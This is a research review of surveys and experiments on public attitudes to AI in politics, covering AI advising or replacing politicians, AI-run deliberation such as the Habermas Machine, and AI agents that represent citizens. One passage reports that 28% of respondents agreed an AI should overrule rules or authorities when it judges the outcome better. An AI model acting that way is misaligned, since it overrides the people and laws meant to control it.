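Members of parliament already use AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article on survey evidence from the UK and Japan, reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for using ChatGPT to draft their speeches. In 2021, the Finnish parliament held an experimental hearing with the language model GPT-3 as an expert witness. In both cases, elected members still made the decisions.

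For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed the British and Japanese public online in November 2024, through YouGov in the UK and Rakuten Insight in Japan. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). One was help ("AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions") and the other was full replacement ("AI or robots taking decisions for politicians"). Neither item included a criticism of politicians or a promise about AI.

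In the UK, support for using AI to help parliamentarians averaged 2.12, and support for using it to replace them averaged 1.40. The Japanese averages were much closer together, at 2.48 and 2.21. Even assistance fell short of 3, the middle of the scale, in both countries. Almost half of the British respondents didn't support assistance at all, and nearly four in five rejected replacement outright. The UK results resemble a pattern that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) describes in the wider literature, in which people tend to accept AI that adds to human capacity and to doubt AI that replaces human judgment.

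Pickering and colleagues left out anyone who skipped a question or answered "don't know" to the main items. That removed a quarter of the British sample and nearly a fifth of the Japanese one, so the averages are based on 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. If people without a firm view of AI were more likely to be excluded, opinion in the population is less settled than these results suggest.

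The researchers then used regression to see who was more supportive. This method estimates how support changes with one characteristic while the others in the model stay the same. The table shows these changes in points on the five-point scale and leaves out those that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | UK: AI helps | UK: AI replaces | Japan: AI helps | Japan: AI replaces |
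|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial (per point, 1–7) | +0.23 | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Is scared of AI (per point, 1–7) | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Knows how AI can help them (per point, 1–7) | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Trusts the government (per point, 1–7) | +0.05 | no clear link | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Further right politically (per point, 0–10) | +0.04 | +0.04 | no clear link | no clear link |
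| Has a university degree | no clear link | −0.16 | no clear link | −0.10 |
| Is a woman | no clear link | no clear link | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Age (per year) | no clear link | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Attitudes to AI matter most. A Briton who fully agrees that AI has many beneficial applications would score about 1.4 points higher on support for AI assisting politicians than one who fully disagrees (0.23 points for each of the six steps between them). The same difference in attitude adds only about half a point to support for AI replacing politicians, so people can be enthusiastic about AI and still not want it to take over from MPs. Graduates in both countries were less willing than others to see AI replace politicians, but no less willing to see it help them.

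Together, these characteristics explain 27% of the variation in British views on assistance and 13% on replacement. The second figure is lower partly because so many Britons gave replacement the lowest score that little variation remained to explain. Pickering and colleagues don't claim that any of these links is causal.

The results on trust in government cast doubt on the popular explanation that support for AI reflects growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Diego Rubio, who ran the IE centre in 2019, suggested that this was probably true of the support in its survey, and Kendal says much the same about young Americans. If mistrust were the main cause, people who distrust their government should be the keenest to replace politicians with AI. In Japan they are slightly less keen than others, and in the UK trust makes no clear difference. The explanation may still be partly right,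 because trust in the government of the day isn't the same as respect for politicians in general. But a poll that reminds people of their dissatisfaction before asking about AI isn't enough to support it.

In Britain, as in the United States, people on the right were more open to AI. Pickering and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they speculate that British conservatives may connect AI with economic growth and national competitiveness. Their regression shows no significant difference between left and right in Japan, although their discussion describes support there as higher on the left.

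### When people can choose to decide for themselves

These surveys all asked about AI taking power from politicians, but none included the option of giving that power to citizens. Round 9 of the Global Dialogues included it when asking how people would most like community decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% wanted to leave the decisions to an AI, and 8.4% to another person. The most popular option was for participants to decide themselves, with AI explaining the issues. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people do not want AI or other people to make community decisions for them.

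Beside the other results, this one looks extreme:

| Survey | Respondents | What the question offered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | 2,500 adults in Europe | AI making important national decisions | 25% preferred it |
| IE University, 2021 | Adults in nine European countries | AI taking some seats in parliament "to maximise your interests" | 51% in favour |
| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | 990 adults in the UK | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly four in five gave the lowest score |
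| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | AI controlling most policy decisions, if it keeps improving | 41% in support |
| Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9 | 1,103 online participants in 69 countries | The most preferred way of handling community decisions | 3.7% chose AI deciding |

The last row differs from the others in recording people's first choice. Someone can support several proposals at once, so a participant who would most like to decide with AI's help might still accept an AI decision as second best. The question was also about community decisions, in which residents can realistically take part. Few people expect to work through a national budget line by line, so the share who would leave that to an AI could be higher.

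Other answers from Round 9 show that willingness to let AI decide depends on the alternative. A third of participants (33.0%) would prefer an AI that applies existing rules and reaches an answer quickly to a longer in-person meeting. The Collective Intelligence Project counts this as a form of assistance, but an AI that applies the rules and produces the answer has, in practice, decided the case. People may find this acceptable because humans wrote the rules, or because they dislike meetings. Fewer (13.5%) would base new policy or rules on common ground identified by an AI.

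The project also asked what AI should never do, even if it decides more accurately than humans. Large majorities ruled out setting a criminal sentence (70.6%) and deciding the rules everyone lives under (65.8%), though about a third of people didn't rule out AI making the rules.

According to the project, people want less AI involvement as the stakes rise. Its two "never" results are weak evidence for this, because they are close together and it isn't obvious that one prison sentence matters more than rules that apply to everybody. IE University's 2024 figures are stronger evidence. In that survey, 23% of Europeans opposed using AI to optimise city traffic, even with supervision, compared with 51% for immigration visas and 64% for parole.

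### Believing that AI would decide better

Far more people think AI could govern well than want it to govern. In Round 9, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times the share who most wanted an AI to decide. Even if everyone who chose the AI was among those who agreed, about nine in ten of those who agreed preferred some other arrangement.

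The figure has barely moved since the project began asking. Tech and Social Cohesion gives it as 38% in Round 4, in May 2025, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38% for Round 6, in August. The project's index for all of 2025 gives 37%. The project says in one place that the result has held steady in every round, and in another that slightly more people agreed each time between March and August 2025. Both can be true if the increases were very small. Differences of about a point are well within the margin of error, and the Round 9 figure gives no sign of a continuing rise.

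The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 gives a conflicting figure of 58%, probably by confusing it with the figure for trust in chatbots. The review does refer to "local elected representatives", and people might rate AI more highly against a town councillor than against a national politician, but a 20-point difference would be surprising. The project has also written that the public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, but fewer than four in ten people agreed in the rounds with published figures.

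People can consistently think that AI would make better decisions than their representatives and still not want it to decide. The "better decisions" question compares AI only with representatives, whereas the question about community decisions also includes the participants themselves. In the town with extra tax to spend, a resident might think an AI would divide the money more sensibly than the council, but that the residents would do better still once an AI had explained the options. She would agree with the statement about better decisions and still vote for the residents to decide.

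In Round 9, 12.1% of participants wanted an AI or another person to decide for them. About three in ten of that group chose the AI, which is not far from the 36.6% who thought AI could do better than representatives. The group contains only about 130 people, so the exact split is uncertain, but the answers suggest that most people don't want to hand a decision over and that AI is a fairly competitive choice among those who do.

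"Better" can also mean several things. An AI could forecast flood damage more accurately than any councillor, but a forecast can't settle whether keeping some residents' basements dry is worth more than a library for everyone, which is partly a question of values. The statement is also about what AI "could" do, so a person may agree with it without expecting the next system the council buys to make better decisions.

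Even someone who expects the AI to get the right answer can deny that it has the authority to decide. A voter may know that her neighbour, an economist, understands taxes better than the finance minister does, and still not want the neighbour to set them. How much weight a person gives to authority seems to depend on what she thinks democracy is for. König (2023), cited by Pickering and colleagues, found that people who judge democracy mainly by its results are more open to AI in politics than those who put more emphasis on participation.

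Outside politics, people also want humans involved even when AI would perform better. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, most Americans said they would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90% of Europeans would prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI.

Still, in one of the 2025 dialogues, a substantial minority (28%) agreed that an AI should overrule the existing rules or authorities when it determines that doing so would lead to a better result. This goes further than thinking that AI could do better, since the AI would act against the people or laws in charge. The result also shows how much wording matters within a single series of surveys. Here people only had to agree or disagree with a statement that specified a better result, while in the question about community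 decisions they had to choose between several arrangements.

### Sharing a decision between politicians and AI

AI could also share decisions with politicians, which would go further than advising them but stop short of replacing them. Starke and Lünich (2020), whose account of legitimacy Pickering and colleagues use, tested this option in a survey experiment with 572 people, reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*. Participants read that politicians alone, an AI system alone, or the two together made EU decisions.

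Participants thought citizens would have the most influence when politicians decided alone. However, they rated politicians and AI deciding together about as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, and they tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. This suggests that people object much more to removing humans than to including AI. Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) studied different degrees of AI influence, such as AI having a quarter of the weight in a decision. Their British respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than human decision-makers.

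Neither experiment shows how much influence AI would have in practice if it shared decisions with politicians. An AI with a quarter of the weight has little effect if the politicians agree, but it can decide the outcome whenever they are evenly split. Similarly, the seats in IE University's 2021 question could let a few algorithmic members determine which laws pass in a closely divided parliament, so a respondent who meant to give AI a minor role might have given it the deciding vote.

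### AI on the ballot

Voters have occasionally been able to act on such views. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI guide the city's policies. Matsuda won about 4,000 votes, or 9%, and came last of three candidates, a few hundred votes behind the runner-up and far behind the incumbent. Two campaigns in 2024 did worse. In Britain's general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", with an AI avatar that talked to voters about policy, and received 179 votes. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller promised to let a chatbot make the mayor's decisions and won about 3% of the primary vote.

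These results are far below the 41% in the Heartland poll and the 51% in IE University's survey, but they are not a clean test of support for AI. Unknown candidates without a major party behind them usually do badly, whatever they propose, and voting for one means giving up the chance to choose between the likely winners. Voters were also judging a particular candidate with a particular piece of software, whereas the Heartland question asked about an advanced AI that had continued to improve. The Tama result is the hardest to dismiss as a joke vote, since the AI candidate came close to the only other human challenger. A fairer test would be whether an established party gained or lost votes for putting an AI in charge of something voters care about.

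## Would people take part in public deliberation supported or run by AI?

About three in four Global Dialogues participants say that a report from an AI would make them more likely to take part in a community decision. In a German experiment, however, people were somewhat less interested in joining a public discussion when they read that AI would help run it. People who deliberated with an AI's help mostly liked it, although their discussions did not always improve in the ways they believed.

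### Help before a decision

Half of the participants in Round 9 most wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided. The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about a personalised AI report on how a decision would affect their household, and 77.2% said that receiving one would make them more likely to take part. In the town with extra tax to spend, a resident near the river might learn how the flood barrier would affect her insurance premium, and a family on the hill might learn how long they would wait for repairs to their street. Among those who said this, at least half of every population group agreed with one participant's explanation that people need information to be sure their decision is reasonable.

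This is good evidence that people want information, but weaker evidence that they want it from an AI. The question didn't include the option of getting the same report from a council officer, and it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical report. A report about their own household also focuses people on their own interests, so it might bring more of them to the meeting but make them less inclined to think about the rest of the town.

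The project did compare AI with human help in four kinds of civic decision:

| Type of decision | Want help from AI | Want help from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyday administration | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Online content rules | 40.9% | 22.2% |

More participants chose AI than human help in all four cases, but AI's share never reached half. At least 17% chose neither for local services, and at least 36% chose neither for online content rules. AI's lead is larger for online content rules than for local services only because far fewer participants wanted human help. If Round 9 is about as precise as the earlier rounds that Hadfield examined, the margin of error on each lead is roughly 12 points. The 11-point lead for local services could then be due to chance, but the other three are probably real.

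Participants were more cautious about AI mediation. While 38.0% thought AI should help find common ground "whenever it might be useful", only 13.5% would base rules on the result. Many people seem willing to let an AI look for common ground, but not to have the council treat the result as a decision.

Doubt about having any influence may keep more people away than lack of information does. Almost half (48.7%) said that one of the main obstacles to having a say was that their view would not change anything, and 45.8% felt their opinion mattered "a little" or "not at all" in the venue most important to them. Because 77.2% said a report would make them likelier to take part, at least about a quarter of participants must have said both that a report would encourage them and that their view would not change anything. Perhaps they would like to understand a decision even if they can't affect it,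 or perhaps they just liked the idea of a report. The project concludes that technology can't solve the problem if people's contributions carry no weight.

### A German experiment with AI moderators

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people react to being told that AI will help run a discussion. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults from an Ipsos online panel in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. They described 12 tasks that an organised deliberation requires, including choosing a balanced group of participants, summarising contributions, mapping areas of agreement, combining opinions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating.

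Each respondent read six randomly chosen descriptions. Three of the six, also chosen at random, gave the task to AI tools, and the other three gave it to humans, usually "human moderators", with little other change in wording. After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining such a session on a seven-point scale. They also rated five statements about its quality, such as whether it ensured a fair discussion and whether they trusted the process.

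Interest was 0.30 points lower on average when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. The share of ratings showing a willingness to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share expecting good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". It is well established in their data but modest, at about 15% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary) for interest. An organiser would lose about one in six of the people who would otherwise be interested.

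Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that processes information and arguments, for instance by summarising contributions or combining opinions. They rated AI and humans about equally at fact-checking. Designers, by contrast, tend to see summaries and maps of arguments as AI's greatest contribution, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is, if anything, less suited to fact-checking than to these tasks. Respondents may have been thinking less about competence than about what they could verify. Anyone can look up a disputed fact, but it is harder to check whether a summary has left out someone's point.

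The penalty also varied with people's views of AI. The table gives Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results for each extra point on an attitude scale. Positive numbers mean a smaller penalty, and negative numbers mean a larger one.

| Attitude or experience | Change in interest | Change in expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial to society | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Sees AI as risky | −0.13 | −0.14 |
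| Attributes human qualities to AI | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Uses AI often | +0.03 | no clear effect |

For a respondent who is average in everything except concern about AI's risks, the penalty on interest is 0.56 (0.30 + 2 × 0.13) if her concern is two points above average, but only 0.04 if it is two points below. General attitudes to technology made no difference, so someone can feel that technology makes her more productive and still dislike the idea of an AI moderator.

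The researchers also asked people who had shown little or no interest in an AI-run session to explain why. Of these 761 respondents, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted the replies into categories.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch infer that AI could create a new "deliberative divide", a gap in participation that follows people's attitudes to AI rather than their education or social background. Organisers already struggle to attract people with little interest in politics, and an AI moderator would put off a different set of people. The problem would be worst when the topic is AI itself. If a citizens' assembly on AI in public services used AI moderators, the people with the strongest objections might decline to join, and the assembly might then report that informed citizens had few serious concerns about the technology.

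The divide is still only a prediction. Respondents said how interested they were in a hypothetical session, and this seems to be a poor guide to who would attend. Income and education made no clear difference to interest, and full-time workers were slightly more interested than others despite having less free time. The design may also have exaggerated the penalty, because respondents saw the AI and human versions within a few minutes of each other, which made the contrast obvious. People invited to a real assembly normally hear about only one format.

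### Private help and shared control

The German respondents seem to have rejected much the same thing that Round 9 participants asked for, since summarising a debate is similar to explaining an issue. One important difference is who uses the AI. A resident who asks her own chatbot to summarise the budget can question the answer, ask for another or ignore it without affecting the meeting. If the organiser's AI summarises what everyone has said, she can't opt out, because the others will act on its version of her views.

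Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, explains why this could undermine a public consultation. Someone who has spent an hour writing to her city about its budget has good reason to feel let down if the AI's summary omits her point or reports a consensus she never agreed to. AI summaries tend to understate disagreement and leave out uncommon views. With thousands of responses, even the organisers may not notice these errors. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes.

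The samples differ too, since the German quotas brought in older people than Round 9's young online panel. But heavier use of AI can explain only a little of the disagreement. The German estimates imply that someone who scored three points higher on AI use would still show a penalty of about 0.21 on interest, down from 0.30. Opinions of AI matter more. The estimates imply a slight preference for the AI version among people whose concern about risks is two points below average and whose belief in benefits is two points above. If the online panel was that much more favourable to AI than the German public, the difference in samples alone could explain the disagreement.

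The two groups were also comparing AI with different humans. The German respondents read about human moderators who would do exactly the same job as the AI. Round 9 participants had to imagine the "human" help, and some may have pictured an overworked clerk or an office with limited opening hours. A chatbot's availability would therefore be an advantage only in the Round 9 comparison.

Neither study put both kinds of question to the same people, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributes. The distinction between private help and shared control has the best support because it also appears within Round 9, where the same panel often chose an AI to explain the issues but rarely wanted to base rules on an AI's account of common ground. Neither the sample nor the German wording can explain this contrast.

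### The Habermas Machine

Few respondents to these surveys have ever used the systems they are asked about. The best-known test with actual users is of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues report experiments with more than 5,700 people in the UK.

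A group of about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model used these paragraphs to draft possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the drafts that did best. Participants then ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce a revised set of statements for another vote.

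Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the selection step as a simulated election. They mention the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes in which a draft that beats every rival head to head always wins. Suppose the machine has three drafts about the town's tax and predicts these rankings for five residents:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
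|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Library now | Repairs now, library later | Flood barrier now |
| 2 | Flood barrier now | Repairs now, library later | Library now |
| 1 | Repairs now, library later | Library now | Flood barrier now |

Only one resident puts "repairs now, library later" first, but it beats both the library and the flood barrier by three votes to two, so it wins. The method can therefore find a compromise that a count of first choices would miss. The method relies on the second model predicting people's preferences correctly, so the real vote afterwards matters.

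To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and were promised a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the analysis controlled for length.

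That advantage is real but narrow. The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups had no chance to criticise a draft and get a better one. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and people took minutes, and on the prospect of working with much larger groups, which they had not yet tested.

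The discussions also brought people's opinions closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. But opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure, in which a mediator hears everyone privately and then proposes a text, than to the AI.

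The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, which rose to 0.36 after the written criticisms. People's own opinions still moved more often toward the majority than toward the minority.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions, with similar results. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony, which a citizens' assembly would normally include. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a badly informed group could get a well-written but badly informed statement.

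Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and many still endorsed them. This doesn't contradict the German results, because an AI mediator could deter some people from taking part and still satisfy those who do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that people in such experiments have already agreed to take part, often for money, whereas real deliberation is voluntary.

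Other critics doubt that common ground is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think discussion should be steered toward agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues answer concerns like Volpe's by arguing that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. Palomo Hernández's objection is harder to answer, since participants write to the machine and never speak to each other. According to *Habermolt* (2026), AI mediators save effort for organisers but not for participants, who must still read, write and come back, and this has led some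 researchers to try AI representatives instead.

### AI in live discussions

In live discussion, people still talk to each other and the software does less. On Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, groups of about 8 to 15 people meet by video without a human moderator. The software manages the speaker queue and the agenda, privately encourages quiet participants to speak, and can suggest arguments the group has neglected. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

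Many people will evidently join a discussion with an automated moderator, though the total doesn't show how many others declined. In an earlier comparison by the platform's developers, participants were about as satisfied as people in a similar face-to-face event. A more informative randomised trial in Finland assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. But a program that manages speaking turns has much less influence than one that drafts the group's conclusions, so these results provide little evidence about the tasks that worried the German respondents most.

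Chatbots have had mixed results as facilitators. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 live groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Relevant facts were scattered among each group's members, so they needed to share what they knew. An AI facilitator got the least active members to contribute more, with little harm to people's attitudes toward the task or the group. But neither AI nor human facilitators improved the groups' decisions.

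In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups of three divide real money among charities after five-minute text discussions. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people tried the task both with and without an AI facilitator. They preferred having one and trusted the process more, most often giving inclusiveness as the reason. But with the facilitator, the groups didn't reach significantly more agreement, and participation was no more equal.

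The facilitators also shifted the share of money going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The discussions were very short and the groups tiny, so the effect could be smaller or larger in a town meeting. Participants who enjoy the discussion and feel included can't easily tell that the facilitator has influenced the result, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether an AI is neutral.

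### Accepting a decision after losing the vote

In any collective decision, some people don't get what they wanted. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent." The resident who voted for the flood barrier shows it if she thinks the town chose the library fairly and keeps paying the tax without feeling cheated. Losers' consent depends on perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision was made fairly and by those entitled to make it. It matters more to a democracy than the winners' satisfaction, because winners have little reason to complain about the procedure.

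Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it. They recruited 181 Americans through Prolific to vote on three proposals about work: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers over foreign applicants. The researchers then told every participant that all three decisions had gone against them.

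The experiment varied two things independently, producing four groups. About half of the participants first gave an AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and views. About half explored a visual map of other people before seeing the result. An AI had placed each person on the map by predicted support for the proposal and had picked out relevant experiences from the interviews. Those who used the map had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range of opinion, and could listen to the people in their own voices.

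For each outcome, the researchers estimated

Y = β₀ + β₁·Interview + β₂·Map + β₃·(Interview × Map) + controls,

where Interview and Map equal 1 for participants who had that experience and 0 for the rest. β₂ is therefore the effect of the map on people who had not given an interview. For people who had, the effect is β₂ + β₃. The table gives β₂ in standard deviations, with 90% confidence intervals.

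| Outcome | Effect of the map without an interview | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Change in support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The effects on trust and understanding are large for a survey experiment. The effects on willingness to abide by the decision and on feeling heard are smaller and would not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Participants hardly changed their minds about the policies. One said in a follow-up interview that knowing people's backgrounds explained their views, "but I still disagree". The map therefore seems to have made defeat easier to accept without persuading participants that the other side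 was right.

The benefit was much weaker for people who had given an interview. For trust, β₃ was −0.53, leaving an effect of only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took the defeat harder. The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. But in a real consultation, the people exploring the map would often have contributed to it, and combining the interview with the map did little to raise trust.

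The comparison was also weak, because participants without the map saw only the proposal and the result, with no arguments or profiles. A leaflet of residents' stories chosen by a council officer might have worked just as well. AI's contribution was to carry out more than 90 interviews in two days and find the relevant passages, which would have taken human staff far longer.

A more troubling limitation is that the researchers fixed the results by selecting profiles so that the crowd on the map appeared to lean against each participant. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it means the map raised trust in a vote that never took place. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, and was reassured by finding their own recording on the map. Another, who had no map, said the process was "rigged". A council could use the same display to make an honest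 vote easier to understand or to make a manipulated one look convincing.

In the follow-up interviews, participants asked for better evidence that their participation had counted. Some doubted that anyone had opened their profile, and one suggested guaranteeing that a minimum number of voters would see each profile. Others wanted a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed, because they didn't see a bare majority as a reason. Almost half of Round 9 participants said they believed their view would change nothing, and these requests address that problem more directly than a personalised report does.

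## Would people let an AI speak or vote for them?

Fewer than one in ten participants in Round 9 of the Global Dialogues would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, although more than a quarter would let one represent their arguments. People who have tried an AI representative mostly find it fair but would still rather speak for themselves. These systems can estimate quite well what a group wants, but they are less reliable for individuals and tend to make errors about the same people repeatedly.

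### From an interview to a vote

To represent someone, an AI system first needs information about her views. It can interview her, use her past votes or survey answers, or rely only on facts such as her age and education. A language model then uses this information to predict her position on a question she may never have considered. Based on that prediction, the system argues for her position, ranks proposals or casts a vote. Some systems also let her review and correct what they did in her name.

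In the town with extra tax to spend, a resident who works evenings might tell her AI agent that she wants the library. During the meeting, someone proposes a smaller library and half of the flood barrier. She has never told the agent what she thinks of the barrier, so it has to guess whether she would accept the deal. An agent that only repeated her words would avoid the risk of guessing wrong, but it couldn't respond to new proposals.

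The guess also depends on the agent's instructions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had a language model vote on policy proposals for people described in short biographies, either as a delegate who follows their wishes or as a trustee who protects their long-term interests. In one example, changing the instruction reversed the vote. The same could happen to a resident who hates public spending but lives beside the river.

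Giving each citizen an AI agent is different from electing one AI politician to serve everybody. The AI candidate in Tama, an example of the second approach, received about 4,000 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes a system in which each person controls their own agent. If residents disagree about a library, their agents can vote on opposite sides, whereas a single AI politician would have to settle the disagreement itself. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) draws the same distinction and notes that existing experiments are still far from creating a "digital twin" of a citizen.

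### What people would allow an agent to do

In Round 9, 30.6% of participants were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments, 26.6% with an AI representing those arguments, and 9.5% with an AI attending a meeting in their place. People seem more reluctant the more of their role the AI takes over. A resident can read and reject an AI's draft, but she can't respond to her neighbours at a meeting the AI attends for her.

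The 4-point difference between generating and representing arguments could easily be chance, and only the drop to 9.5% is large enough to be convincing. The percentages also don't show how far the three groups overlap. The share of participants comfortable with at least one of the three roles could be anywhere from 30.6%, if everyone who accepted a larger role also accepted the smaller ones, to 66.7%, if nobody chose more than one.

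The low figure for meetings also doesn't prove that people expect the AI to represent them badly. They may enjoy seeing their neighbours, or think it rude to send a machine. Some may have pictured a meeting they could attend themselves, an option the resident on the evening shift doesn't have. None of the three items mentioned voting.

The Collective Intelligence Project devoted Round 6, held in August 2025 with about 1,000 participants, to AI agents. According to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the project developed the round with a Stanford-led forum of technology companies, which held its own discussions that November. The project distinguishes an agent that acts *for* someone, such as by making a booking, from one that acts *as* that person, and expects the line between them to blur.

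About eight in ten participants preferred an AI agent that asks permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that makes it slower. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake. Three-quarters of participants thought automatic refunds for an AI's financial errors were very important. Hardly anyone had let an AI handle money, and just over 5% had used AI for civic or community organising.

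These questions concerned money, medical suggestions and family logistics, so they are only indirect evidence about politics. But they suggest a problem for any voting agent, which would save its owner much less time if she had to consider and approve every vote. A mistaken vote is also harder to correct than a mistaken purchase, since a town can't get its money back for a library it has already built.

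### Trying out an AI representative

The best evidence on how people react to being represented comes from Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They had 746 Americans, recruited through Prolific, help divide budgets among priorities in AI policy, such as giving people control of their data or limiting government surveillance. Each participant tried three methods in random order:

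- joining a text discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public;
- giving a short interview to an agent, which then spoke for the participant in such a discussion;
- giving a short interview to a single AI, which wrote the budget alone.

Out of 10, participants gave the direct discussion an average of 7.6, the personal agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agent "recovered" 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The calculation is

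share recovered = (agent − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI).

The study measured satisfaction in three ways, and the result depends on which measure the formula uses. The table gives the advantages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Direct discussion over single AI | Agent over single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Satisfaction after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
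| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

The published 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction figures. The fairness result is stronger, because participants rated the agent about as fair as direct discussion.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but these judgments explained almost none of their preference for taking part directly. This suggests that a more accurate agent would not remove this preference, because people also value speaking for themselves. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". However, taking part directly meant typing to four AI agents, which some people found hard to keep up with. When asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had experienced in the study, participants were evenly split.

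Some participants thought their agent had given in too easily, and one said it was "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were more in favour of being represented. However, an agent that argues harder for its owner also reduces everyone else's influence. In thousands of further discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that a person's budget had more effect on the result when their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact numbers or spoke later.

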